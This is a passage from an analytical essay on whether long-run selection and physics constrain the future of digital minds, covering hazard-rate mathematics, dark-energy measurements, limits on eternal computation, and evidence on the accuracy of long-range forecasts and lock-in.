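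Carlsmith lists several ways for the assumption to fail. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. The most effective strategy may involve suffering or tyranny, so using it would destroy what good agents wanted to protect. They may have to defend fragile biological humans, and they may devote resources to preventing their values from drifting while their rivals don't. Careless agents may also gain by moving faster, even when they are making mistakes by their own standards. None of this shows how large the disadvantages would be, but even a small one could matter a great deal over the number of generations that Hanson's race allows.

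The danger from locusts also depends on the physics of space colonisation and war. If every expanding civilisation soon reached about the same maximum speed, burning more resources would bring little advantage, and if defence were easy, settled galaxies would be safe. Carlsmith says people often tell him they are confident that space warfare favours the defender, but he doesn't share their confidence. If they are wrong, civilisations would have to keep building weapons for as long as there were locusts, even if they wanted to use their galaxies for other things.

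## What infinite time implies in probability and in physics

Whether a possible event must eventually happen depends on how its chance changes over time and on whether the universe lasts long enough. People often assume that it must, and arguments about digital minds rely on this assumption when they conclude that every protective government must one day fall or that every fitter variant must one day appear.

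### When "possible" becomes "certain"

Let $h(t)$ be the hazard rate, the chance per year that an event happens at time $t$ if it hasn't happened already. The chance of getting through a short interval $dt$ without the event is $1-h(t)\,dt$. Multiplying these chances together gives the probability that the event hasn't happened by time $T$:

$$S(T)=\exp\left(-\int_0^T h(t)\,dt\right)$$

The event is certain to happen eventually only if the integral grows without limit. If the integral levels off at some number $H$, the probability that the event never happens is $e^{-H}$.

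Suppose that a government protects conscious minds from competition, and that its chance of falling starts at one in a million per year. That chance might stay constant. If the government keeps improving its defences, the chance might instead shrink by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7) every million years, or more slowly, as $1/(10^6+t)$, where $t$ is the government's age in years.

| Yearly chance of falling | Survives a million years | Survives a billion years | Survives a trillion years | Survives forever |
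|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 37% | $10^{-434}$ | practically 0 | 0 |
| Shrinks by a factor of $e$ every million years | 53% | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| Shrinks as $1/(10^6+t)$ | 50% | 0.1% | 0.0001% | 0 |

In the last row, the government is certain to fall, but the average time until it falls is infinite because a few extremely long survivals dominate the average. If its chance of falling were a tenth as large in every year, it would still have a 25 per cent chance of surviving a trillion years.

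After a million years, the government's chances of having survived under the two shrinking hazards differ by only three percentage points. Nobody could tell which hazard applies by watching a single government, but only the quickly shrinking one allows it to last forever. A constant hazard, which the philosopher Christian Tarsney uses to estimate how long the effects of present actions last, makes eventual failure certain by assumption. If the constant hazard and the quickly shrinking one are equally likely, the government has an 18 per cent chance of lasting forever.

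Backups could make a hazard shrink fast enough. Suppose that each copy of an archive has a one in ten chance of perishing in any year, independently of the others, and that the survivors replace lost copies at the end of the year. With $n$ copies, the chance of losing them all in one year is $10^{-n}$. The archive keeps four copies from age 100 to age 1,000, six until age 10,000, and two more each time its age grows tenfold. Its total hazard after age 100 is then

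$$0.09+0.009+0.0009+\dots=0.1$$

so it has about a 90 per cent chance of lasting forever. At the age of a trillion years, it needs only 24 copies. But if it can never have more than 24, a chance of $10^{-24}$ per year remains, and over infinite time the archive is certain to perish. Lasting forever in this way therefore takes an unlimited supply of matter, as well as copies that never all fail for the same reason.

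The same sum applies to the appearance of new variants. If a society has a one in a thousand chance per year of letting a dangerous kind of mind appear, and halves that chance every century, the total hazard over all time is 0.2, which leaves an 82 per cent chance that no such mind ever appears.

### Which permanent state comes first

An absorbing state is one that a system can enter but never leave. Extinction is the obvious example. Lock-in might be another, and so might the loss of every trait that uses more resources than it brings in. If all three are absorbing and the chance of entering each one in a given period doesn't shrink over time, then given infinite time the world is guaranteed to end up in one of them.

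It doesn't determine which one. Suppose that lock-in has a constant hazard $a$ and the loss of costly traits has a constant hazard $b$. The chance that neither has happened by time $t$ is $e^{-(a+b)t}$, so the chance that lock-in comes first is

$$\int_0^\infty a\,e^{-(a+b)t}\,dt=\frac{a}{a+b}$$

With more possibilities, each one's chance of coming first is its hazard divided by the sum of all the hazards. If the hazards per million years are 4 for lock-in, 5 for the loss of costly traits and 1 for extinction, the chances are 40, 50 and 10 per cent respectively. The average wait for the first of these events is 100,000 years, and the infinite time after it has no effect on the outcome.

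Early conditions can matter even more when an opportunity is brief. Suppose that lock-in is possible only during the first thousand years, with a one-in-a-thousand chance each year, while the loss of traits that reduce fitness has a one-in-a-million chance each year forever. Lock-in comes first 63 per cent of the time. Doubling the annual chance of lock-in raises this to 86 per cent, while doubling the annual chance of loss barely changes it.

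Treating the loss of all costly traits as one event also exaggerates the chance that it happens before lock-in. Suppose that minds have ten costly traits, each of which disappears independently at the same rate as lock-in arrives. Each trait then has an even chance of surviving until lock-in. All ten disappear before lock-in only if lock-in is the last of the eleven events, which has a probability of one in eleven because each event is equally likely to come last.

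Some locked-in states may not be permanent. Digital minds could restore a lost trait from an archive, and a rare shock could break a lock-in. If the world enters and leaves lock-in about once every million years, and has a one in a billion chance of extinction per year, it will switch about a thousand times on average before everyone dies. Over infinite time, the world ends up in a state with no exit, even if that state is very hard to enter. This gives no special reason to expect a Malthusian equilibrium or an economy of stripped-down minds, since both can end in extinction.

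### Finite matter and the cost of a thought

The archive that keeps adding copies needs a continuing supply of matter. But the expansion of space has been speeding up, driven by what physicists call "dark energy". If the density of dark energy stays constant, a ship leaving today at almost the speed of light can never reach a galaxy that is now more than about 17 billion light-years away. An expanding civilisation's resources could therefore grow with the cube of time at first, but that growth would eventually end.

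Computing with a fixed stock of matter uses up energy. According to Landauer's principle, named after the physicist Rolf Landauer, erasing one bit releases at least

$$kT\ln 2$$

of heat, where $T$ is the temperature of the surroundings and $k$ is Boltzmann's constant. A patient civilisation could save energy by waiting for the universe to cool. But constant dark energy creates a horizon, a distance beyond which no signal can ever reach us, and this horizon gives off very faint radiation. *Gravity can significantly modify classical and quantum Poincare recurrence theorems* (2016) puts its temperature at about $10^{-29}$ degrees above absolute zero. The afterglow of the Big Bang will be colder than that once the universe has expanded by a factor of $e$ seventy times over, which takes a little more than a trillion years.

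At that temperature, erasing a bit takes about $10^{-52}$ joules. If a civilisation could convert all the $10^{70}$ atoms in Hanson's estimate for our galaxy into energy, it could erase about $10^{112}$ bits. A hundred billion minds that each erased $10^{13}$ bits a second could then run for about $3 \times 10^{80}$ years. Real machines would fall far short of this, partly because heat escapes extremely slowly from anything so cold.

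In 1979 the physicist Freeman Dyson proposed a way for a mind to think forever on a finite store of energy. He assumed that the universe would keep cooling without limit. A mind that cools along with the universe thinks more slowly, but each thought uses less energy. If the mind has a billion thoughts at one temperature and another billion each time the temperature halves, its total energy use is proportional to $1+\tfrac12+\tfrac14+\dots=2$. Infinitely many thoughts therefore use twice as much energy as the first billion.

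Dyson's full scheme also includes hibernation, since a cold mind produces heat faster than it can get rid of it. If the mind's temperature falls as $t^{-\alpha}$, its total thinking and total energy use are proportional to

$$\int t^{-2\alpha}\,dt \qquad\text{and}\qquad \int t^{-3\alpha}\,dt$$

For any $\alpha$ between one third and one half, the first integral is infinite and the second is finite.

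The horizon's radiation defeats this scheme because it stops the temperature from falling below a minimum, so the energy needed for a thought stops falling too. Lawrence Krauss and Glenn Starkman made this objection in *Life, The Universe, and Nothing* (2000). They also argued that even without dark energy, a civilisation could collect only a finite amount of information, so conscious life could not be eternal. *The Beginning and the End* (2013) reports that Dyson rescued the core of his argument by replacing digital computers with analog ones, but it also cites Dyson himself as saying that the scheme fails if the expansion keeps accelerating.

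Landauer's limit applies only to erasing information, so a computer that never erases anything might avoid it. *The Beginning and the End* describes how such a computer could simulate a whole universe on a clump of matter that drifts forever through ever emptier space. Krauss and Starkman granted that this was possible in theory, though they criticised it. Even if it worked, the clump would have finite memory.

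### Why a finite system repeats itself

A memory of three bits has eight possible states. A deterministic program that uses only this memory must return to an earlier state within eight steps and then repeat the same cycle forever. A mind that fills $10^{15}$ bits has about $10^{3 \times 10^{14}}$ states. It could run for an extremely long time without repeating itself, but it couldn't have infinitely many different thoughts. Likewise, a finite world has room for only finitely many kinds of mind, so selection can't keep producing new ones forever.

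A program may settle into a cycle that never includes its starting state, because two different states can lead to the same next one. The basic laws of physics, as far as anyone knows, don't merge states like this in an isolated system. A finite isolated system must therefore eventually return arbitrarily close to its starting state. Henri Poincaré proved this for classical mechanics in 1890, and a similar theorem holds in quantum mechanics.

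Dyson, Kleban and Susskind, in *Disturbing Implications of a Cosmological Constant*, applied the idea to the universe in 2002. (This is Lisa Dyson, not Freeman.) A cosmological constant is dark energy whose density never changes. Their illustration is a sealed box with all its gas packed into one corner. The gas spreads out, and for a while it can form complicated structures, perhaps even life. Then it fills the box evenly and nothing of interest happens until, by chance, the molecules gather in the corner again. The typical wait is about

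$$T_r \sim e^{S}$$

where $S$ is the entropy of the evenly spread gas, roughly the logarithm of the number of ways to arrange its molecules. They argue that everything inside our horizon behaves like such a box, with an entropy of about $10^{120}$. The wait is then about $e^{10^{120}}$, a number so large that it makes no visible difference whether one counts in seconds or in billions of years. They suggest that dismissing such times as unphysical may show "extreme temporal provincialism".

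If they are right, no state is absorbing. Given infinite time, every lost trait and every extinct mind would be certain to return infinitely often. No trait would then disappear for good, which is the opposite of the conclusion of the argument from selection.

Small accidents would be far more common than a whole new universe. *de Sitter equilibrium as a fundamental framework for cosmology* (2009) gives the probability of finding a small lump of matter that formed by chance as

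$$P=\exp\left(-\sqrt{S\,S_{BH}}\right)$$

where $S_{BH}$ is the entropy of a black hole with the same mass. For a lump of one kilogram, a little lighter than a brain, this is about $e^{-10^{68}}$. Over infinite time, most minds might then be isolated brains that form by chance and die almost at once. Physicists call these Boltzmann brains, and many of them take any theory that predicts a majority of such brains to be wrong.

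Dyson and colleagues found a related problem. About $e^{10^{100}}$ arrangements of matter look like today's universe, but only about $e^{10^{10}}$ of these could have developed from the orderly beginning that cosmologists believe in. Almost every recurrence that looked like our world would therefore have arisen through a series of extremely unlikely coincidences. They assume that the universe has a true cosmological constant, that the region inside the horizon is a closed quantum system with finite entropy, and that this region never loses information. They conclude that perhaps our universe doesn't have a true cosmological constant.

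Other physicists doubt that an empty universe of this kind could last until a recurrence. *The Trouble with de Sitter Space* speculates that such a universe always decays sooner. *Quantum Exclusion of Positive Cosmological Constant?* (2014) argues that quantum effects rule out both recurrences and Boltzmann brains.

### Whether dark energy is constant

Astronomers can test whether dark energy is constant by measuring how fast the universe expanded at different times. They describe dark energy by $w$, the ratio of its pressure to its energy density. A cosmological constant has $w=-1$ at all times. To allow for change, they usually write

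$$w(a)=w_0+w_a(1-a)$$

where $a$ is the size of the universe relative to today. If $w$ is above $-1$, dark energy thins out as space expands.

The Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI) maps the positions of galaxies. *DESI DR2 Results II* (2025) used more than 14 million galaxies and quasars from the instrument's first three years. A cosmological constant fitted these data well on their own, but less well when they were combined with data on the afterglow of the Big Bang and on exploding stars, which astronomers use to measure distances. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) breaks down the result by catalogue of exploding stars. *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026) then ran a similar test with six years of observations from the Dark Energy Survey. A team at the University of Queensland has since reanalysed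 2,884 exploding stars from several decades of surveys, according to The Brighter Side of News' *2,884 exploding stars deepen the mystery of dark energy*.

Physicists state the strength of such evidence in sigma. If dark energy is constant, there is about a 1 in 370 chance of getting a result of 3 sigma or more by luck. Physicists usually want 5 sigma before they announce a discovery.

| Data | Evidence for changing dark energy |
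|---|---|
| DESI and Big Bang afterglow | 3.1 sigma |
| The same, with exploding stars | 2.8 to 4.2 sigma, depending on the catalogue |
| Dark Energy Survey alone | 2.2 sigma |
| Dark Energy Survey and DESI | 2.3 sigma |
| Dark Energy Survey, DESI and Big Bang afterglow | 3.0 sigma |
| Queensland catalogue, galaxy maps and Big Bang afterglow | 3.1 to 3.3 sigma |

These six results share much of their data, so they are not independent confirmations. Abbott and colleagues call the preference for changing dark energy weak. The Queensland team also found only weak support when it used a Bayesian comparison, which penalises the more flexible model. *Cosmological constraints from the DESI DR1 Bispectrum Full-Shape and DR2 BAO* (2026) notes that recent reanalyses of exploding stars have reduced the disagreement with a cosmological constant.

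If astronomers assume that $w$ never changes, they get a value close to $-1$. *Dark Energy Survey Year 6 Results* (2026) finds $-0.981$, with no significant preference for that value over a cosmological constant. This doesn't contradict the table, because a changing $w$ can average close to $-1$. In Abbott and colleagues' best fit to all their data, $w$ is $-0.82$ today but was $-1.14$ when the universe was half its present size. The same formula puts $w$ above 1 by the time the universe has quadrupled in size and lets it rise without limit after that, so it is useful for summarizing the past but not for predicting the far future.

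Experts still disagree about the evidence. Schilling (2026), in *Dark energy could be fading*, reports that the astrophysicist Catherine Heymans is "very convinced" that the universe may be expanding differently than expected. The cosmologist George Efstathiou notes that the DESI team puts the chance that its result is a fluke at one in 50,000, and says he is even more confident that the team's interpretation is wrong. DESI has finished its planned five-year survey of more than 47 million galaxies and quasars, and Centrum.cz's *47 milionů galaxií na jedné mapě* reports that the team expects to complete the full analysis in 2027.

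### A universe that ends

If dark energy is fading, the length of the future depends on what remains afterwards. A small positive constant would leave a horizon and a minimum temperature, so any civilisation could think only a finite amount. If nothing remained, the universe could keep cooling, which is one of the conditions Dyson's scheme needs. A negative constant would pull space back together. *Principle of no paradoxical Universe* (2026) adds the possibility that dark energy strengthens again and eventually tears everything apart.

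Luu, Qiu and Tye (2025), in *The Lifespan of our Universe*, work out when a collapse might happen. In their model, dark energy is the sum of a negative cosmological constant and the energy of an axion, a hypothetical and extremely light particle. The axion's energy currently outweighs the negative constant, but will thin out like ordinary matter. In a simplified version of the model, the expansion rate $H$ then obeys

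$$\frac{H^2}{H_0^2}=\frac{\Omega_m}{a^3}+\Omega_\Lambda$$

where $H_0$ is today's rate, $\Omega_m$ measures matter (including the axion) and $\Omega_\Lambda$ measures the constant. When $\Omega_\Lambda$ is negative, the right-hand side reaches zero at a finite size, and the expansion turns into a collapse. With their best-fitting values of 2.61 and $-1.61$, this happens when the universe is 17 per cent larger than today. A more exact calculation gives 69 per cent larger, about 11 billion years from now. Everything collapses some 9 billion years later, when the universe is 33.3 billion years old.

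These dates are much less certain than they look. Luu and colleagues say that a wide range of values fits the data nearly as well. They think a negative cosmological constant is more likely, but they still consider a positive one with no axion acceptable. Schilling calls a collapse a "remote possibility".

A collapsing universe might still allow unlimited thinking. *The Beginning and the End* quotes the physicist David Deutsch on the omega-point theory, in which a universe finite in space and time still allows an unlimited number of computational steps. Minds would have to think faster and faster as their surroundings were crushed and heated, and nobody knows how to build a mind that could do this.

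### Selection with a deadline

If the future is finite, a small enough advantage may not have time to win. If a population of digital minds has one generation a day and the universe ends in 20 billion years, there is time for about 7 trillion generations. A type would then need an advantage of about two parts in a trillion per generation to grow from one in a million minds to half of them. To do so in a million years, it would need an advantage of about four parts in a hundred million.

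Finite matter weakens that claim even if time is infinite, because it limits the size of the population. With a hundred billion minds that can have descendants, luck matters more than selection for any advantage much smaller than one in a hundred billion. Suppose a variant that uses fewer resources has an advantage of $s=10^{-13}$, and accidental changes in either direction are equally common. By Kimura's formula for the chance of fixation, the more efficient variant replaces the less efficient one about $e^{2Ns}$ times as readily as the reverse, where $N$ is the size of the population. Here that ratio is only 1.02, so over infinite time the population would have the more efficient variant about 50.5 per cent of the time.

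Traits that are hard to remove are also more likely to last if time is finite. In the invented example of a mind that can be improved only by three simultaneous changes, chance alone takes about a hundred billion years on average to find them. If the universe ends in 20 billion years, the probability of finding them before then is about 18 per cent. An event with a one in a trillion chance per year would be certain to happen given infinite time, but has only a 2 per cent chance of happening in those 20 billion years.

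None of this helps a trait that puts its carriers at a noticeable disadvantage and that a single edit can remove. A variant with an advantage of 0.1 per cent takes about 38 years to spread to half the population, and 20 billion years is more than 500 million times as long. *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization* (Baum, Armstrong and colleagues, 2019) concludes that a civilisation broadly like today's is unlikely to persist into the distant future, especially given what will happen to the Earth and the Sun. For digital minds, too, the chance that disadvantageous traits survive depends mainly on whether anyone protects them in the first few centuries or millennia, long before any physical limit of the universe applies.

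## How far into the future such arguments can inform

Bostrom and Hanson reason about what selection and population growth will do over millions of years, but people find it hard to forecast even the next few decades. Some critics conclude that we can learn almost nothing from arguments about such long periods, though they disagree about why.

### Doubts about forever

Hanson shares some of these doubts. In *Robin Hanson on Distant Futures and Aliens*, a podcast interview, David Wright asked him whether social science has any immutable laws. "I don't like to make claims about forever", Hanson replied. He thinks proofs that something can never happen have a bad record. He called the industrial revolution the main event of the last thousand years and said it would have been hard to foresee at the start of that period. He also thinks the range of possible minds is enormous, so how humans behave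 in groups today is a poor guide to how all future minds will behave.

In *Alexander on Age of Em*, he likewise offers no assurances about ems beyond their early era. But he doesn't think this uncertainty rules out forecasting. In the discussion under *Non-Malthusian Scenarios*, he told Wei Dai that he was giving best estimates, not claims he held with 99.9 per cent confidence. Wei Dai answered that he was more interested in the full range of outcomes than in the single best estimate.

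Wei Dai worries about possibilities that nobody has listed. Suppose there are six known ways to avoid a Malthusian future, each with an independent 10 per cent chance. The chance that none of them happens is 53 per cent. If there are six more that nobody has thought of, each equally likely, that chance falls to 28 per cent. Someone who knew only the first six would wrongly think a Malthusian future more likely than not.

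One reader suggested a possibility by comparing society to the human body. Chemical signals usually stop healthy cells from dividing too much, and the immune system kills most malignant ones. Based on selection alone, we would expect cancer to take over every body, because a cell that divides without limit outgrows its neighbours. The reader thought that a society might likewise contain runaway breeding indefinitely if it added new layers of control quickly enough. But unlisted possibilities could also make things worse. For example, those controls might fail in ways nobody has imagined. Wei Dai's warning is therefore a reason to be less confident, but not to expect a comfortable future.

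The commenter who called Hanson's view "essentially non-empirical" saw little evidence that most past societies lived close to the limit of what their land could support. He thought the Malthusian claim could then fit history only on an extremely long view, which no evidence could contradict. Another commenter asked whether anything could change Hanson's mind, given that people have been making such predictions since Malthus and have kept being wrong. A third suggested that Hanson would change his mind if he saw evidence that populations won't grow as he assumes, or a way to keep increasing wealth once people are getting all they can from every atom.

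Nobody can check a forecast about the next million years, but researchers can check its premises now, which is a good answer to the objection that the forecast is untestable. They can study family sizes to learn whether children inherit a preference for large families, and bacteria to learn whether adaptation continues in a constant environment. But no experiment can show that the premises will still hold in a million years.

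### The record of long-range forecasts

In 1900 the engineer John Watkins published 28 predictions about life a century later. Hanson cites them as a successful long-range forecast, but Alexander, in *Book Review*, judged only eight even somewhat correct. Watkins did best when he described technology slightly beyond what already existed, such as telephones that could call anywhere in the world. But he also expected strawberries as large as apples, cities with all their traffic underground, and the eradication of insects.

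One of Watkins's mistakes was to predict that English would drop the letters C, X and Q because they were inefficient. Alexander points out that Hanson reasons in the same way about digital minds when he assumes that a more competitive future will have more efficient institutions. All three letters are still in use because people would have to drop them together. A writer who drops them alone saves very little effort and becomes harder to read. English may still lose the letters in a thousand years, but Watkins was wrong about the century he was describing.

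Hanson also cites a collection of about a thousand technology forecasts, which were significantly more accurate than chance even 10 to 25 years ahead. The 1967 book *The Year 2000* was 80 per cent correct about computers and communications and 50 per cent correct about other technology. Alexander replies that these forecasts covered only 10 to 30 years, and that most were simple numerical estimates, not descriptions of a whole society.

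Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for more systematic evidence and concluded that we can learn very little from past exercises about whether long-range forecasting works. Many of the forecasts are too vague to score. One from 1964 said that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, without saying how accurate a reliable forecast had to be. Others were precise, such as a 1980 forecast that the world would have 6.35 billion people in 2000 (it had about 6.1 billion). But forecasters rarely gave probabilities, and researchers usually had no simple method to compare the forecasts with, such as extending the existing trend. In many cases, nobody seems to have planned to check the results.

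Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024), in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics*, avoided several of these problems. They scored forecasts that 13 people made in 1988 and 34 made in 1997. The forecasters estimated the chance that particular countries would openly acquire nuclear weapons within 5, 10 and 25 years. The 1997 group also estimated the chance that particular borders would change. The researchers chose these subjects because they change slowly, which gave the forecasters a reasonable chance of success.

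They scored each forecast with the formula

$$(f-x)^2$$

where $f$ is the forecast probability, and $x$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. Someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.25. The table compares the average scores of specialists and other forecasters with those of two simple rules. One rule gives every country the average rate of change, which nobody could have known in advance, and the other always predicts no change.

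| Subject and horizon | Specialists | Other forecasters | Average rate | No change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, 5 years | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Nuclear weapons, 10 years | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Nuclear weapons, 25 years | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, 5 years | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Borders, 10 years | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| Borders, 25 years | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 | 0.23 |

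Over 25 years, nuclear specialists showed real skill, giving an average probability of 72 per cent to the events that happened and 9 per cent to those that didn't, even though they spent only about a minute on each country. Specialists on borders did no better than the other forecasters.

The evidence is still thin. The nuclear results depend on just three countries that changed status: India, Pakistan and North Korea. Tetlock and colleagues say they favoured the forecasters by asking easy questions about a calm period of history. They also point out that one catastrophe could have changed who looked skilful. In 1997, nuclear specialists put the chance of a nuclear attack within ten years at 5 per cent on average, while the other forecasters put it at 13 per cent. If an attack had happened, the specialists would have scored worse than the others on that question.

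The forecast errors grew by about 0.002 a year for nuclear weapons and 0.005 a year for borders. If they kept growing at those rates, then after about 45 years border forecasts would be no better than always answering 50 per cent, and the nuclear specialists' forecasts would reach that point after about 120 years. Nobody knows whether the errors would keep growing at a constant rate, and other subjects may be easier or harder to forecast. But these results do not support detailed forecasts about the politics of digital minds a thousand years from now.

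The study also found that forecasters who saw a sizeable risk in the first five years usually raised their estimates too little for longer periods. This mistake matters more as the period lengthens. A constant risk of 10 per cent every five years adds up to 41 per cent over 25 years and 88 per cent over a century. People who rely on intuition may therefore underestimate how likely a protective government is to fall eventually.

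### Events that cancel the effects of an action

Tarsney, in *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism*, examines the view that what we should do now depends mainly on effects more than a thousand years away. He gives several reasons to doubt that we can predict such effects. Forecasts get worse with distance, small differences at the start can have large consequences in complex systems, and there are few examples in history of anyone correctly predicting events even centuries ahead. He also cites a 2013 analysis that found long-term technology forecasts did worse than random guesses, though Muehlhauser was not convinced by its model of guessing. Even a good forecast of the far future might not help anyone change it.

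Tarsney then builds a model of how long an action's effects last. Suppose that someone acts today to make a good state of the world more likely a thousand years from now. After that, random events may cancel the difference. A catastrophe might destroy the good state, or another cause might have brought it about anyway. If such events happen at a constant rate of $r$ per year, the chance that the action still makes a difference after another $t$ years is $e^{-rt}$. The expected value of the action is

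$$p\int_0^{T} v(t)\,e^{-rt}\,dt$$

where $p$ is the increase in the chance of reaching the good state, $v(t)$ is how much better that state is per year than the alternative, and $T$ is the time when the universe or the planet can no longer support intelligent life.

His example compares two ways of spending $1 million. Public health programmes would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work to prevent human extinction would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion, a deliberately pessimistic guess. In one version, humanity settles space at a tenth of the speed of light, with 300 million people around the average star, and in the other it stays on Earth. The table gives the value of the extinction work as a multiple of the value of the health programmes.

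| Cancelling events per year | Value if people settle space | Time by which 99% of that value has arrived | Value if people stay on Earth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.0003 | 10,000 years | 0.00001 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 3.3 | 100,000 years | 0.0001 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 33,000 | 1 million years | 0.001 |
| 1 in a million | 47 million | 5.6 million years | 0.01 |

Preventing extinction is the better choice if cancelling events happen less than about once every 7,400 years if people settle space, or once every 83 million years if they don't. These thresholds depend heavily on the pessimistic guesses. If the money reduced the risk by one in ten billion, and life on Earth later became a hundred times more valuable, one event every 170 years would be rare enough even without space settlement.

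Nobody knows $r$, and averaging over its possible values strongly favours the long term. Suppose people settle space, and $r$ has a 99 per cent chance of being one in a hundred and a 1 per cent chance of being one in a million. Preventing extinction is then worth about 470,000 times as much as the health programmes, and nearly all of that value comes from the 1 per cent case. Tarsney accepts that such averages strengthen the argument, but warns that they can make a decision depend on tiny probabilities of enormous benefits.

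The model covers any action meant to have lasting effects, including the design of the first digital minds. Selection might cancel the effects of that work. If competition eventually produces the same kind of mind from any starting point, giving the first ems kinder personalities makes no permanent difference. A more certain endpoint is easier to predict but harder to change. People can therefore influence the minds of the far future only if early differences survive.

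### Whether lock-in would make effects last

Tarsney assumes a constant rate partly to keep the model simple, and partly because new dangers may replace old ones. People a century ago could not have imagined most of the threats to humanity's survival that worry experts today. The philosopher William MacAskill and Assadi argue in Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) that the effects of some present actions need not fade, because lock-in could happen this century. They think lock-in this century is at least as likely as extinction.

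They describe two ways it might happen. AI systems that can copy themselves exactly might enforce a constitution indefinitely. Or rival groups might divide up space and each keep what it first acquired, which would work if star systems were much easier to defend than to attack. An attacker would have to hit targets light-years away, while defenders could shield themselves with clouds of dust or threaten to destroy whatever the attacker wanted.

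An advantage that looks temporary could then become permanent. In one of their examples, a dictator who has secured ten years in power uses them to secure another twenty. During those twenty years, he gains AI that can keep his regime in power forever.

Adding lock-in to Tarsney's model greatly raises the chance that an action has a lasting effect. Suppose cancelling events happen at a rate of one in a hundred per year for a century, after which lock-in prevents them. An action then has a 37 per cent chance of making a permanent difference. Without lock-in, its chance of still mattering after 10,000 years would be about one in $10^{43}$.

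But the claim that a locked-in system would last is also a forecast over astronomical lengths of time about machines that nobody has built. Forethought gives reasons to think such a system is possible, but doesn't give a measured failure rate. A weaker claim would still matter a great deal. A locked-in system with a one in a million chance of failing each year would last a million years on average, which is long enough to answer most objections that effects fade within centuries.

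MacAskill and Assadi also doubt that evolutionary forces could make a single kind of society inevitable. They expect future people to understand these forces well enough to coordinate against them, and think that an immortal dictator would not be bound by them. It is plausible that future people will understand these forces, but people can understand a race and still be unable to stop it. If lock-in does happen, the far future will depend on who holds power at the time and what they want, which makes it easier to influence but harder to predict from general principles.

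### Where the stone comes to rest

People who find arguments about the very distant future useful can reply that it is often easier to know where a process ends than how it gets there. A stone rolling down a hillside will probably end up at the bottom, even though nobody can predict every bounce. Tetlock and colleagues similarly point out that engineers can't say exactly when a house built on a slope will slide, but can estimate how quickly the risk rises with the steepness of the hill and the type of soil.

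Lenski's bacteria provide a biological example, since the rise in their average fitness was predictable even though the arrival of citrate-eating was not.

Hanson told Wright that competition has shaped life for billions of years and is among the "most robust things" for predicting strange worlds. Competitors don't need to understand one another, or even know that they have rivals, so competition can operate among minds very unlike ours. He grants that it might become weaker or more limited, but expects it to remain strong for a long time.

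He also expects some products of competition to last. Capable agents will probably always need senses, memory and ways to choose between actions, and will benefit from anticipating what others do. They will use language and build institutions to help them coordinate. Coordination makes the future harder to predict because it is one of the main ways to restrain competition, and if both are permanent, we still need to explain which will prevail.

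The comparison with a stone also depends on the shape of the hill. A population may stay on a local peak, as a stone may stop on a ledge. There may also be several possible end states, such as extinction, lock-in and an economy of stripped-down minds. Someone may intervene before the population reaches any of them. New technology could even turn a trait that used to be a disadvantage into an advantage along the way.

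Even someone who knows that digital minds will reach a Malthusian equilibrium may not know what those minds will be like. If they have only traits whose benefits justify the resources they use, they might be affectionate and fond of jokes, or they might feel nothing.

### What general premises can establish

The claims about digital minds vary greatly in how much anyone would need to know about the future to justify them.

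| Claim | What supports it | What nobody knows |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in income must eventually slow | Limits on matter and on the value people can get from it | When it will slow |
| A population that copies itself freely ends up near subsistence | Copying can outpace growth in resources | Whether anyone will limit copying |
| A trait that always lowers fitness becomes a smaller part of the population | Inheritance and a lasting disadvantage | Whether a given disadvantage will last |
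| Friendship, play and curiosity disappear | The same mechanism | What these traits will earn and cost |
| Nobody is conscious at the end | Bostrom's story of outsourced minds | Which designs will win, and which designs are conscious |
| Every attempt to control competition eventually fails | A risk of failure that stays high enough forever | How that risk will change over millions of years |

The first claim is the most secure because it depends on physical limits and arithmetic rather than politics or psychology. It would fail if we are badly wrong about those limits. The next two are also fairly secure, but only because they are conditional. The phrase "a population that copies itself freely" leaves open whether any population will be allowed to do so. A forecast that most future minds will be poor also requires judgements about governments, military technology and what those minds will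 want.

Each further assumption a forecast needs makes it less likely to be right. If a forecast needs five independent assumptions to hold, and each has an 80 per cent chance of doing so, the chance that all five hold is about 33 per cent. This applies to hopeful forecasts too. The prediction that a wise world government will preserve human values, for example, depends on that government forming in time, choosing good values and surviving.

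A conditional claim can still be useful to someone who can affect the condition. An engineer who knows that a house will slide if its foundation is too shallow can dig a deeper one without knowing when the next storm will come. A government might limit the copying of digital minds because it accepts that unrestricted copying leads to subsistence wages, even if it can't predict what its rivals will do.

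A longer horizon can make some claims more certain. Nobody knows whether income per person will still be growing by 2 per cent a year in a century, but physical limits almost certainly rule out growth at that rate for a million years. A longer horizon doesn't make it easier to predict whether digital minds will still enjoy one another's company, because that depends on the benefits and drawbacks of friendship in economies that don't exist yet.
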